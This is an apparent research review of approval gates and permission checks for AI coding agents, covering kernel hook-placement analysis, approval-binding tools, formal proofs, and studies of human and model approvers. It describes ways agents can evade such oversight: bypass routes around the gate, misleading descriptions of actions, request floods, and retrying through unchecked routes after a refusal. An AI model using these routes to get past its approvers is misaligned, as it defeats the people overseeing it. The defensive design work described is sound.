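| Limit | Reversible work in one project | Payments, messages and other irreversible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One command in one project, across sessions | One tool in one session |
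| Arguments | The full command, with paths inside the project | Fixed recipients and accounts, with caps on amounts and text |
| Expiry | Some weeks, or earlier if the project's permissions change | Hours, with a maximum number of uses and a total cap |

In both columns, the user also needs a way to list and withdraw rules, and the harness must look up the current rule before each call. Otherwise, a running session could keep using a permission the user has withdrawn.

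A saved allow rule should remove the approval prompt for matching actions but leave the other checks in place. In tests of Claude Code, *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that a hook still blocked a destructive command after the user had saved an allow rule that matched it.

Argument limits give little protection for a command such as `npm test`, which runs code the agent can edit. Tying the rule to a digest of the test files would prompt the user again after almost every edit, causing the fatigue that Bui wants to avoid. For these commands, the rule should apply only inside a sandbox that blocks the network and confines writes to the project. The user's standing approval then covers only the effects the sandbox allows, whatever the code does.

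*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found few systems that combine low effort for users with precise policies and deterministic enforcement. It lists low effort and continuing control over earlier policies among the field's main concerns. It is unknown whether narrow rules would spare users enough prompts. ASU's grants made no difference in its simulation of fatigue, because none of the benchmark's tasks repeated a similar action.

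## How can anyone verify that no route skips the check?

Developers can verify that every route they know about goes through the gate by analysing the source code and testing each route. Neither method covers a plugin that someone installs after the audit. Added code must therefore be confined so that it can cause effects only through the gate. Developers can then verify the confinement instead of every plugin.

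### How Linux developers looked for missing checks

The closest precedent is the Linux Security Modules framework, which puts authorisation hooks into the kernel's source code. Each hook is a call that checks an operation against the installed security policy before it can go ahead. *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, by Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, reports 216 hooks in version 2.4.16 of the kernel. Developers had placed them by hand, close to the operations they protect, so each hook checks the same object that the kernel then uses. But requests no longer pass through a single entry point, so somebody has to show that every sensitive operation has a hook in front of it.

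Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, turned this into a problem of type checking. A variable's type tells the compiler what kind of value it holds, and the compiler rejects code that supplies the wrong kind. CQUAL is a tool that lets programmers add their own labels to types in the C language. The researchers defined two labels, "unchecked" and "checked", and applied three rules:

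1. Every variable that refers to a controlled object, such as a file, a process or a network socket, starts as unchecked.
2. Every function that reads or changes such an object accepts only a checked one.
3. An authorisation hook turns an unchecked variable into a checked one.

CQUAL reports an error if any chain of function calls leads from the creation of a variable to a sensitive operation without passing a hook, because an unchecked variable then reaches a function that requires a checked one. The kernel had too many variables to label by hand, so a modified compiler and some scripts did most of the labelling.

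The table shows the results for version 2.4.9. The error rates imply that the four parts of the kernel had about 2,200 controlled variables in total.

| Part of the kernel | Variables with a warning | Share of controlled variables | Call paths with a warning | Call paths left after removing harmless functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 57 | 10% | 73 | 37 |
| Memory management | 17 | 9% | 18 | 14 |
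| Networking | 308 | 22% | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 384 | about 17% | 524 | 126 |

Most of the 524 warnings were false alarms. Many came from 19 functions that only initialise an object or count how many users it has, and the researchers had to identify these by reading the code. They demonstrated one exploitable flaw. The kernel checked a file, then looked it up a second time before locking it, so it could lock a different file from the one it had checked. A later release fixed this.

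Some warnings did not lead to repairs. A program that has mapped a file into its memory can keep reading it after losing permission, and the framework's developers chose to document this behaviour and keep it. Other warnings concerned work the kernel starts by itself, such as saving a crashed program's memory to a file. This work skips checks that a program's own requests would get. An agent harness also has actions that start without a tool call, such as scheduled scripts.

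A result with no warnings would not have proved complete mediation. The analysis left out global variables, which made up less than 2 per cent of controlled objects, and it could miss an object that the code reached through a field of another object. It also assumed that all access to the kernel's sensitive data goes through 12 kinds of object.

### Watching the kernel run

In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002), the same three researchers also recorded which authorisations came before each operation in a running kernel. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so if an operation has an authorisation on one path but not on another, the difference probably points to a mistake. This method can find errors before anyone has written down which permission each operation needs.

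One of the errors was in an old version of the call that sets a process's groups. It lacked the hook that the newer version had. The standard C library no longer used the old version, so running ordinary programs would never have revealed the gap. An agent harness that keeps an old interface for compatibility could have the same problem, and a tester who uses only the current interface would miss it.

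Runtime analysis covers only code that runs, and one benchmark in the study by Edwards and colleagues exercised about 20 per cent of the kernel. Static analysis covers many more paths, but it is hard to determine from it which permission an operation needs. Jaeger and colleagues therefore combined them, learning the requirements from the running kernel and checking them throughout the source code. The two analyses led developers to add or revise five hooks.

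### Could software place the checks itself?

*Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2005) presents TAHOE, a tool for choosing where hooks should go. It works out what each hook authorises and what each kernel function does, then matches them. It recognises what a function does using about 100 patterns that the researchers wrote by hand in a week. For example, it classifies a function as removing a directory if the function sets the directory's size to zero and lowers its link count.

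TAHOE could analyse the file hooks that developers had placed at 40 locations. It missed a hook at four of these locations and added an unnecessary one at 13. At 12 locations for network sockets, it missed none and added four unnecessary ones. One of the misses occurred because nobody had written the necessary patterns. TAHOE therefore still relied on human judgment to describe operations, though not to place hooks, and an incomplete description still left an operation unprotected.

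Twenty years after the first analysis, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, searched the paths from system calls to privileged functions in Linux 4.18.5. Their tool, PeX, reported 45 new errors, of which kernel developers confirmed 17. The errors include missing, redundant and inconsistent checks. In one case, two system calls could read where a symbolic link points, but only one had the hook for reading links. The other had only a general hook for its own call, so a policy that allowed that call but forbade reading links would not have stopped it from reading them.

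Linux has had many more expert reviewers than any agent harness, and researchers had been looking for this kind of error since 2002. Harnesses that nobody has analysed this way probably have such gaps too.

### Applying the method to a harness

The kernel method carries over to an agent harness in four steps:

1. List the protected effects, such as sending data out, deleting files and spending money.
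2. Find every function that can cause one of them.
3. Show that each of these functions is reachable only through the gate.
4. Repeat the work whenever a plugin, a setting or the harness itself changes.

Developers can build the third step into the code with types. Suppose the functions that send mail, write files and start programs accept only an "approved call", and only the gate can create one. If a developer then adds an SDK route and forgets the gate, the type checker reports an error before release. The label should also specify what the approval covers. Zhang and colleagues extended their method with a separate label for each permission, because some operations need several permissions. In a harness, the approved call could carry the digest of the exact action.

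Python and TypeScript let programmers override the type checker, and code can bypass the protected functions by calling the operating system directly. The build should therefore also fail if any part of the harness outside those functions uses libraries for accessing files, running programs or connecting to the network.

Testing provides a second kind of evidence. The table below is for the email-summary agent, under a policy that lets it read the mailbox without approval but requires approval before anything leaves the machine.

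| How the agent runs | Send the summary with the mail tool | Upload it with a shell command | Upload it with a plugin | Read the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a terminal | Wait for the user | Wait for the user | Wait for the user | Run |
| Through the SDK | Wait for the program's approver | Wait for the program's approver | Wait for the program's approver | Run |
| As a subagent of a terminal session | Wait for the user | Wait for the user | Wait for the user | Run |
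| Headless, with no approver | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Run |

The last column is needed because a harness that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. Each of the nine "wait" cells needs three tests, one each for a "yes", a "no" and no answer. The summary must leave exactly once after a "yes" and must not leave in the other two cases. With three tests for the refusals and four for the mailbox, that makes 34.

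The tester should replace the model with a script that makes the same tool call every time. A real model might not upload the file, and the test would then pass even if there were no gate. The tester should also look for the summary at its destination, such as a test mail server, because the harness's own log may omit an action that bypassed the gate. Kodathala and colleagues took both precautions in their audit and experiments. With the gap in the first section's example, the cell for shell commands through the SDK would fail because the file would reach the test server before anyone approved it.

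The table can't reveal a route that nobody listed. To look for unlisted routes, developers can adapt the kernel researchers' runtime method. They run the agent on ordinary work, record its effects at the operating-system boundary, and match each protected effect with an approval. A protected effect without an approval came through an unlisted route or a faulty check. Like the kernel benchmarks, this method covers only what the agent does during the recording.

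### When to repeat the tests

Jaeger and colleagues identified four changes after which a kernel developer should review the hooks again. Each has a close equivalent in a harness.

| Change in the kernel | Equivalent change in a harness |
|---|---|
| A function once judged harmless performs a new sensitive operation | A tool exempt from approval gains a new effect |
| Someone edits a function that needed labels by hand | Someone edits code that a reviewer had to judge by hand, such as the rules for reading shell commands |
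| A new variable produces a warning | A new tool, plugin or server can cause a protected effect |
| A known warning has a new, shorter path | A new interface leads to an existing effect |

The kernel analysis added about ten minutes to a build, so developers could run it routinely. Harness developers need the same automation. According to Morph's dates, Claude Code went from version 2.1.259 to 2.1.280 in 20 days in September 2026, which is too fast to audit each version manually.

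### Tools that analyse approval code

*From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents APAS-Finder, a tool that looks for misplaced checks in agent software. After a person approves an action, the software may save it, reload it and look up its arguments again. A check that runs before one of these steps may not protect the action that finally runs.

They define the goal as X(G, c) ⊆ S(G), where X(G, c) is the set of actions that run under approval G in context c, and S(G) is the set of actions that G authorises. If the person approved one exact action, S(G) contains only that action.

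APAS-Finder represents the steps from approval to execution as a graph. Wherever an outsider could influence a value that matters to the action's effect, it records an obligation to protect that value. The software can meet an obligation by using a protected copy of what it checked, or by checking the complete action again and running it before anything can change.

Suppose a workflow resumes after an approval. It first reloads the workflow file, which creates one obligation. It then looks up the target, the content and the operation from data that may have changed, which creates three more. Freezing the workflow file meets only the first obligation, while a complete check at the moment of execution meets all four.

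The researchers applied seven repairs to each of four modelled approval systems, and APAS-Finder correctly predicted whether the repair would work in all 28 cases. A simpler rule, which accepted any complete check at the end, was right in only 16. It accepted four inadequate repairs because it ignored the gap between checking and running. The researchers wrote the models themselves, so these results don't show how often the tool would be right about unrelated programs. In released software, five repairs that APAS-Finder predicted would work blocked all 60 test actions that fell outside the approval.

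Drawing the graph is the hard part. On four released packages, automatic methods recovered 26 or 27 of the 35 steps, and fewer than half of the facts about which values each step could change. Two analysts then reviewed the candidates, taking a median of 63 minutes per package. Both found enough evidence to accept the model of only one package and left the other three unresolved. When the researchers introduced one mistake at a time, three of the six mistakes, including a missing step, led the tool to classify an inadequate repair as safe.

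The guarantee therefore holds only if the graph includes every path to the effect. APAS-Finder can show that a check on a known path is misplaced, but it doesn't establish that all paths are known.

One of its results supports marking approvals explicitly in the code. In a separate set of eight cases, a rule based only on which fields the software checked was right in four. CodeQL, a widely used code analysis tool, was right in all eight once the researchers had specified which functions check and use an approved action and what each approval covered. Ordinary tools may be good enough if developers make these functions easy to identify in the harness.

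*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists other tools that analyse agent code. AgentProof checks the structure of workflow graphs, and Agent Audit looks at data flows, credentials and privileges in Python applications. Adam and colleagues summarise the effects of an agent's tools and check whether those tools use a sandbox. These could supply parts of the analysis, such as the list of effects, but the paper does not describe any of them as checking that approval comes before every effect.

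### What the proofs leave out

A machine-checked proof can give much stronger evidence about how a gate decides than a test can. But a system rules out unapproved effects only if every protected effect reaches the gate and the gate decides correctly. The existing proofs establish parts of the gate's correctness and assume that every protected effect reaches it.

*Agenra* has a core written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs about its programs. The core checks each call and uses up the permission and any approval before the surrounding Python code runs the tool. If a mail server sends a message but fails to confirm it, a retry can't send a duplicate because the approval has already been used. In the paper's main example, the agent may send Alice one summary of a report. The core rejects an edited summary under the old approval. It also rejects an identical summary that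 the agent has generated again, because the approval refers to one particular stored value.

These proofs cover functions that run in the deployed system, but not the Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to the core and runs the tools. They also assume that calls arrive one at a time, that tools have only their declared effects, that reviewers judge correctly, and that every relevant effect passes through a point included in the model. Ordinary Python objects form the boundary between the agent and the core, which according to the paper does not isolate arbitrary Python code. A plugin that runs in the same process would therefore have to be trusted.

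*Agenra* also shows why permissions need new tests when they change. Suppose an agent may delete A once and B once, and the system searches the agent's permissions in order, starting with the one for B. Someone then widens that first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. It can then no longer delete B, which is a legitimate task, but it can delete A a second time, which is forbidden.

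The system can certify that a revision keeps existing workflows working. In a test of 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that kept them working and none of the 30 that didn't. The certificate doesn't mean the revision is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report preserves every workflow but permits a second approved send.

Kodathala and colleagues analysed their ASU gateway with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol across any number of sessions. They checked 53 lemmas, or formal statements, covering ASU and six comparison designs. All had the expected result, but some were supposed to fail, so the total is not a count of guarantees for ASU. For example, when the researchers removed the step that uses up an approval, only the single-use property failed, which is evidence that the model can detect that fault.

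The results for ASU depend on up to three hypotheses. H1 is that the person bases their decision on the trusted part of the approval card, not on the agent's explanation. H2 is that only the device's owner can enrol the first key, and H3 is that the page displays the same action that the device signs.

| What the proof establishes | Hypotheses it needs |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None |
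| The user's device signed the action that ran | H2 |
| An outsider with the public key can verify what the device signed | H2 |
| The person approved the action that ran | H1, H2 and H3 |

When the researchers dropped any one of the hypotheses, Tamarin found an attack. Without H1, the agent could describe a small payment to a friend while requesting a large one to someone else. The device's signature would still be valid for the large payment, so the property in the second row of the table would hold, but the one in the last row would not.

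Agenra's proofs are about running code, while ASU's are about a model of its protocol. The researchers tested ASU's gateway, which is about 5,600 lines of Python, but did not prove it correct. They also assume that the gateway mediates every consequential effect, so their proofs do not cover any route to a mail server or file system that bypasses it. If a company leaves such a route open, the agent can send an unapproved email even though the proofs still hold. Tether's proofs have a similar limit, since they begin after other software has translated the system calls.

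### Plugins that arrive after the audit

The kernel researchers had all the source code, but Zhou and colleagues still had great difficulty with indirect calls, in which the kernel calls whatever function a component has registered. For example, the general code for writing a file calls a different function for each type of file system. Their version of the kernel had 115,000 places with such calls, too many for the existing precise methods.

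A harness's dispatcher calls tools in much the same way, but the analysis is harder because some of the code doesn't exist yet. A user may install a plugin next month, and an MCP server may run on another company's machine and change without notice.

The harness can store a digest of each tool's definition when somebody reviews it. If the definition changes, the harness treats the tool as new and holds all its calls for approval until the tests have run again. This catches a changed description or a new argument, but not a change in behaviour that leaves the definition the same, whether the tool runs in a plugin or on a remote server.

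For effects on the user's own accounts and files, confinement works better than repeated inspection. In the merge example from *Guarded Commits*, only the component that validates approvals should hold the credential for merging, because an agent that also has it can call the merge service directly. Developers then need to know which processes can read the credential, rather than what every plugin does. They can test this by confirming that the service refuses a merge attempted from inside a plugin's process without an approval.

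Confinement also determines whether the mechanism can be "small enough" for Anderson's third requirement. Plugins that run inside the gate's process are part of the mechanism, so every plugin update makes the last verification out of date. If they run in separate processes without credentials, reviewers can concentrate on the gate and the rules that confine the plugins. ASU's 5,600 lines and the 910 lines of Chinaei's proxy are few enough for people to read in full.

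Separate processes still depend on the operating system to keep them apart, and the Linux kernel that Zhou and colleagues analysed has 15.8 million lines of code. A gate on an ordinary computer can therefore be small enough to verify only if we don't count the kernel as part of it.

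## If every action is checked, which ones should a person decide?

A person should decide whether to allow actions that are hard to undo or that depend on something only that person knows. Fixed rules or a model can decide the rest. This is compatible with complete mediation, which requires every action to be checked, but not necessarily by a person.

A system can check every action while asking a person about very few of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits and ran. The other 720 needed to go beyond those limits, so a second model reviewed them, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.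 If the user had been the approver, Codex would have had to ask about all 720.

### Everything, the serious cases, or almost nothing

The argument for asking the user about every action is that only they know what they want. Wang and colleagues argue that models can't yet replace human judgment, and their reasons apply very widely, though they don't recommend a prompt for every action. A request such as "fix this bug" omits most of what a reviewer would need to judge a borderline action. A better model can't supply the missing information, and text that misleads the agent may mislead a reviewing model too. Asking every time also spares developers from sorting actions into safe and dangerous, which they could get wrong. But answering every prompt takes the user's attention. Wang and colleagues write that a single refactoring task can trigger dozens of prompts and turn users into "OK-button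 machines", and prompting by default for MCP tools would add many more.

Cloudflare, which sells network and access-control services, favours asking people for approval rarely. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock sets out the company's view that the system should fix each task's limits before the task starts. A nightly accounting agent, for example, might have ten minutes to read two ledgers and a payment processor's report and post a summary to the finance channel. The harness and the network refuse anything outside those limits and allow actions inside them without asking anyone, except for high-risk actions, which a person must approve. People also decide what each kind of task may do, but they can't widen the limits of a running task, so a careless approval does limited damage.

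Silverlock supports this with the example of Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people clicked through it. This is an analogy from experience, and the article contains no measurements of agent users. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives similar advice, dividing actions by impact and reversibility into those that run freely, those that run while an operator is notified, and those that wait for a person's approval. Both schemes depend on someone classifying actions correctly, and neither helps if the harm comes from a series of steps that each look minor.

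Anthropic and OpenAI let a model decide most cases, arguing from how users already behave. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips them. A model should therefore be compared with a typical user in a hurry, who may have switched the prompts off, rather than with an ideal reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often when a model is the reviewer. In their tests, the model denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. They also write that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could still make a request that looks harmless.

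### How closely do people look?

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67 per cent among the other respondents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code later doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or disclose a password without changing the code.

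Respondents who knew about the risks did not report reviewing actions more closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less closely. These findings rely on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general.

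Three experiments recorded people's actual decisions. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

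| Experiment | How common the bad requests were | Share of bad requests that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wauters's game | About 34% of commands | About 66% |
| Yan's simulated day, with a prompt for every action | 39% of actions | 59.6% |
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |

The game produced 409,000 decisions, but its average result is a poor guide to ordinary work because players were under time pressure, knew it was a test and had no files at risk, and about a third of the commands were threats. The results are more useful for comparing commands. Players missed 12 per cent of the blatantly destructive ones and 35 per cent of those that went outside the task's scope, for instance to read credentials. They did worst on a command that ran a project script under a familiar name, although the script's contents were on the screen. They also blocked a routine deletion of old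 build files 45 per cent of the time, so many of them were guessing, both when they approved commands and when they blocked them.

People refused a much smaller share of bad requests when such requests were rare, as they normally are at work. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that rarity was the reason. Anthropic's testers were also working in somebody else's environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Still, a catch rate from a test full of threats is probably too high for a developer who sees one dangerous command a month.

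People seem to refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. But removing harmless prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Those participants refused 53.9 per cent of the seven, no better than people who had to answer all 18 prompts. The study took about 11 minutes, perhaps too short for fatigue to matter, but the result suggests that many people approved these actions because they seemed helpful, not because they were tired. For example, 88 per cent of those with a prompt for every action agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

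How the agent asks for approval also matters. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, people who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people engage more when they can see where the work is going.

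### How well do models decide?

Anthropic ran its own reviewing model on the same dangerous commands that its testers had seen. The model blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89.0 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers had stopped only six that the model let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 and raised the catch rate to 89.6 per cent, but a person would have had to answer a prompt for every action. Anthropic was testing its own product on commands that were dangerous by design, and the experiment didn't measure how much harmless work the model would have blocked.

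Models do much worse when an action is wrong only because the user didn't intend it. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewing models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. When the agent tried to delete a colleague's files, the reviewing model approved the action.

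| Reviewing model in | Out-of-scope actions approved | Out-of-scope actions approved with the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The table shows the results of resubmitting the same recorded actions, which Yang and colleagues did before and after adding one sentence to the request that said which files, jobs or branches the agent could touch. In the original runs, the models approved 54 to 93 per cent of out-of-scope actions. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in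 384 runs.

The benchmark makes its requests ambiguous on purpose, the Claude Code figures rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than real users would write. Even so, the study explains how a model can look excellent in Anthropic's test and poor in this one. A model can recognise a command that would be dangerous in almost any project, but it can't know whose files the user had in mind. That supports Wang and colleagues' point about missing information. It doesn't follow that the user must approve each action, since one sentence at the start accounted for most of the improvement in these tests.

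Codex's remaining errors show a fault in how its reviewer combined its ratings of authorisation and risk. In one set of runs with the scope stated, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A fixed rule could send every poorly authorised action to the user, whatever its risk rating.

Models also need an accurate description of the action. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models refused 30 per cent of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98 per cent when they saw the card that the ASU gateway generates from the actual call. Every model improved. For these requests, the source of the description mattered more than the choice of model, since even the worst model with the card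 refused 90 per cent of the harmful ones, compared with 52 per cent for the best model without it.

The card also led the models to refuse 16 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with none when they judged from the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the test materials used in place of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. A fuller display still gives any approver more to object to, so developers should measure how often approvers refuse harmless requests as well as how often they approve harmful ones.

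### Repeated requests

An approver who is usually right can still fail if the agent can keep asking. Suppose the approver accepts each harmful request with probability m, independently of the others. The chance of accepting at least one of n requests is then 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 0.05, that is 5 per cent for one request, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty. Fatigue would increase this chance by raising m as the requests continued.

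Kodathala and colleagues tested such floods against a simulated person who overlooks some details. Without limits on requests, the flood succeeded every time. ASU allows one pending request at a time, restricts how often the agent can ask, merges duplicates and locks the agent out after repeated refusals. With these safeguards, floods still succeeded between 45 and 60 per cent of the time. The exact figures depend on the assumed error rates, but limits alone don't solve the problem because they reduce n in the formula and leave m unchanged. The researchers could measure flood protection in seven agent runtimes, and none of them limited floods within a run.

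A refusal could also cover more than one request. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. If a user could answer "don't send this file to anyone", the harness could refuse later attempts without asking again, as long as it recognised other actions with the same effect.

### Which weakness matters most?

A gate stops a harmful action only if the action reaches it, the approver decides on the action that would really run, and the approver says no. If these are independent, the share of harmful actions that the gate stops is at most

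S = c × b × a

where c is coverage, the share of harmful actions that reach the gate. The second factor, b, is binding, the share of those for which the approver's decision applies to the exact action. The last, a, is the approver's catch rate. S is an upper limit because an agent may try again after a refusal. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Coverage (c) | Binding (b) | Catch rate (a) | Most the gate can stop |
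|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tired approver | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 16% |
| The same approver, with every route covered | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% |
| The same approver, with perfect binding | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 18% |
| A much better approver | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 65% |
| The better approver, with half the harmful actions bypassing the gate | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 36% |

With the tired approver, perfecting the coverage or the binding adds two percentage points, while a better approver adds almost fifty. In the last row, coverage is the limit, because even a perfect approver could stop only 45 per cent, while covering every route would raise the figure to 72 per cent. Developers should therefore find the smallest factor before they work on the others.

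The factors are not always independent. An agent that turns to unchecked routes after a refusal lowers the effective coverage. Developers who extend coverage by adding more prompts may also lower the person's catch rate, which automatic checks don't affect.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated that tradeoff with an approver who grows more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of sessions with no approval prompts, 35 per cent when every action required approval, and 31 per cent when prompts covered only amounts and new payees. That 31 per cent consisted of 25 per cent in which the policy allowed the harmful action without approval and 6 per cent in which the approver made a mistake. Fewer prompts made the simulated approver far more reliable, but the harmful actions allowed without approval cancelled most of the gain. The ranking of the three settings depends on the assumptions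 about fatigue, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't give a reason to prefer one setting.

### Dividing the decisions

The evidence is against relying on people to spot the occasional dangerous command in a stream of ordinary ones, which they do badly and models do better. People contribute more by saying what the task covers. Developers seem to want this role. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of respondents had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or took a wrong direction, compared with 34 per cent because of a risky command. When asked where agents should pause, 65 per cent chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent chose ambiguous instructions.

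A broad rule written in advance, such as "ask me before spending money," doesn't specify what the task needs. It is a poor substitute for a description such as "book the airport ride and nothing else." In a third version of Yan's experiment, participants set one standing rule for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Overall, their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people prompted for every action.

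For the email-summary agent, the user could state at the start that the summary may go to one named colleague. A fixed rule can then let the agent read the mailbox and save the file, and a model can check that the message contains only the summary. If the agent wants to add another recipient, the user should decide, because only the user knows whether that person may read the summary, and nobody can recall the message once it is sent. If a system can hold an action's effect, as Kairos does, it can wait to ask the user until the consequences are clearer. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

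### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

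The EU AI Act has no general rule that a person must approve each action. Its closest requirement covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work. This resembles the "buddy" check that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

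These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment now in force, moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the date for high-risk AI built into products as 2 August 2028. Acting by itself doesn't make an agent that edits code high-risk, but an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk. A lender that uses such an agent could comply without a prompt for every tool call, but it would find it harder to show effective oversight if its staff approved nearly everything they saw.
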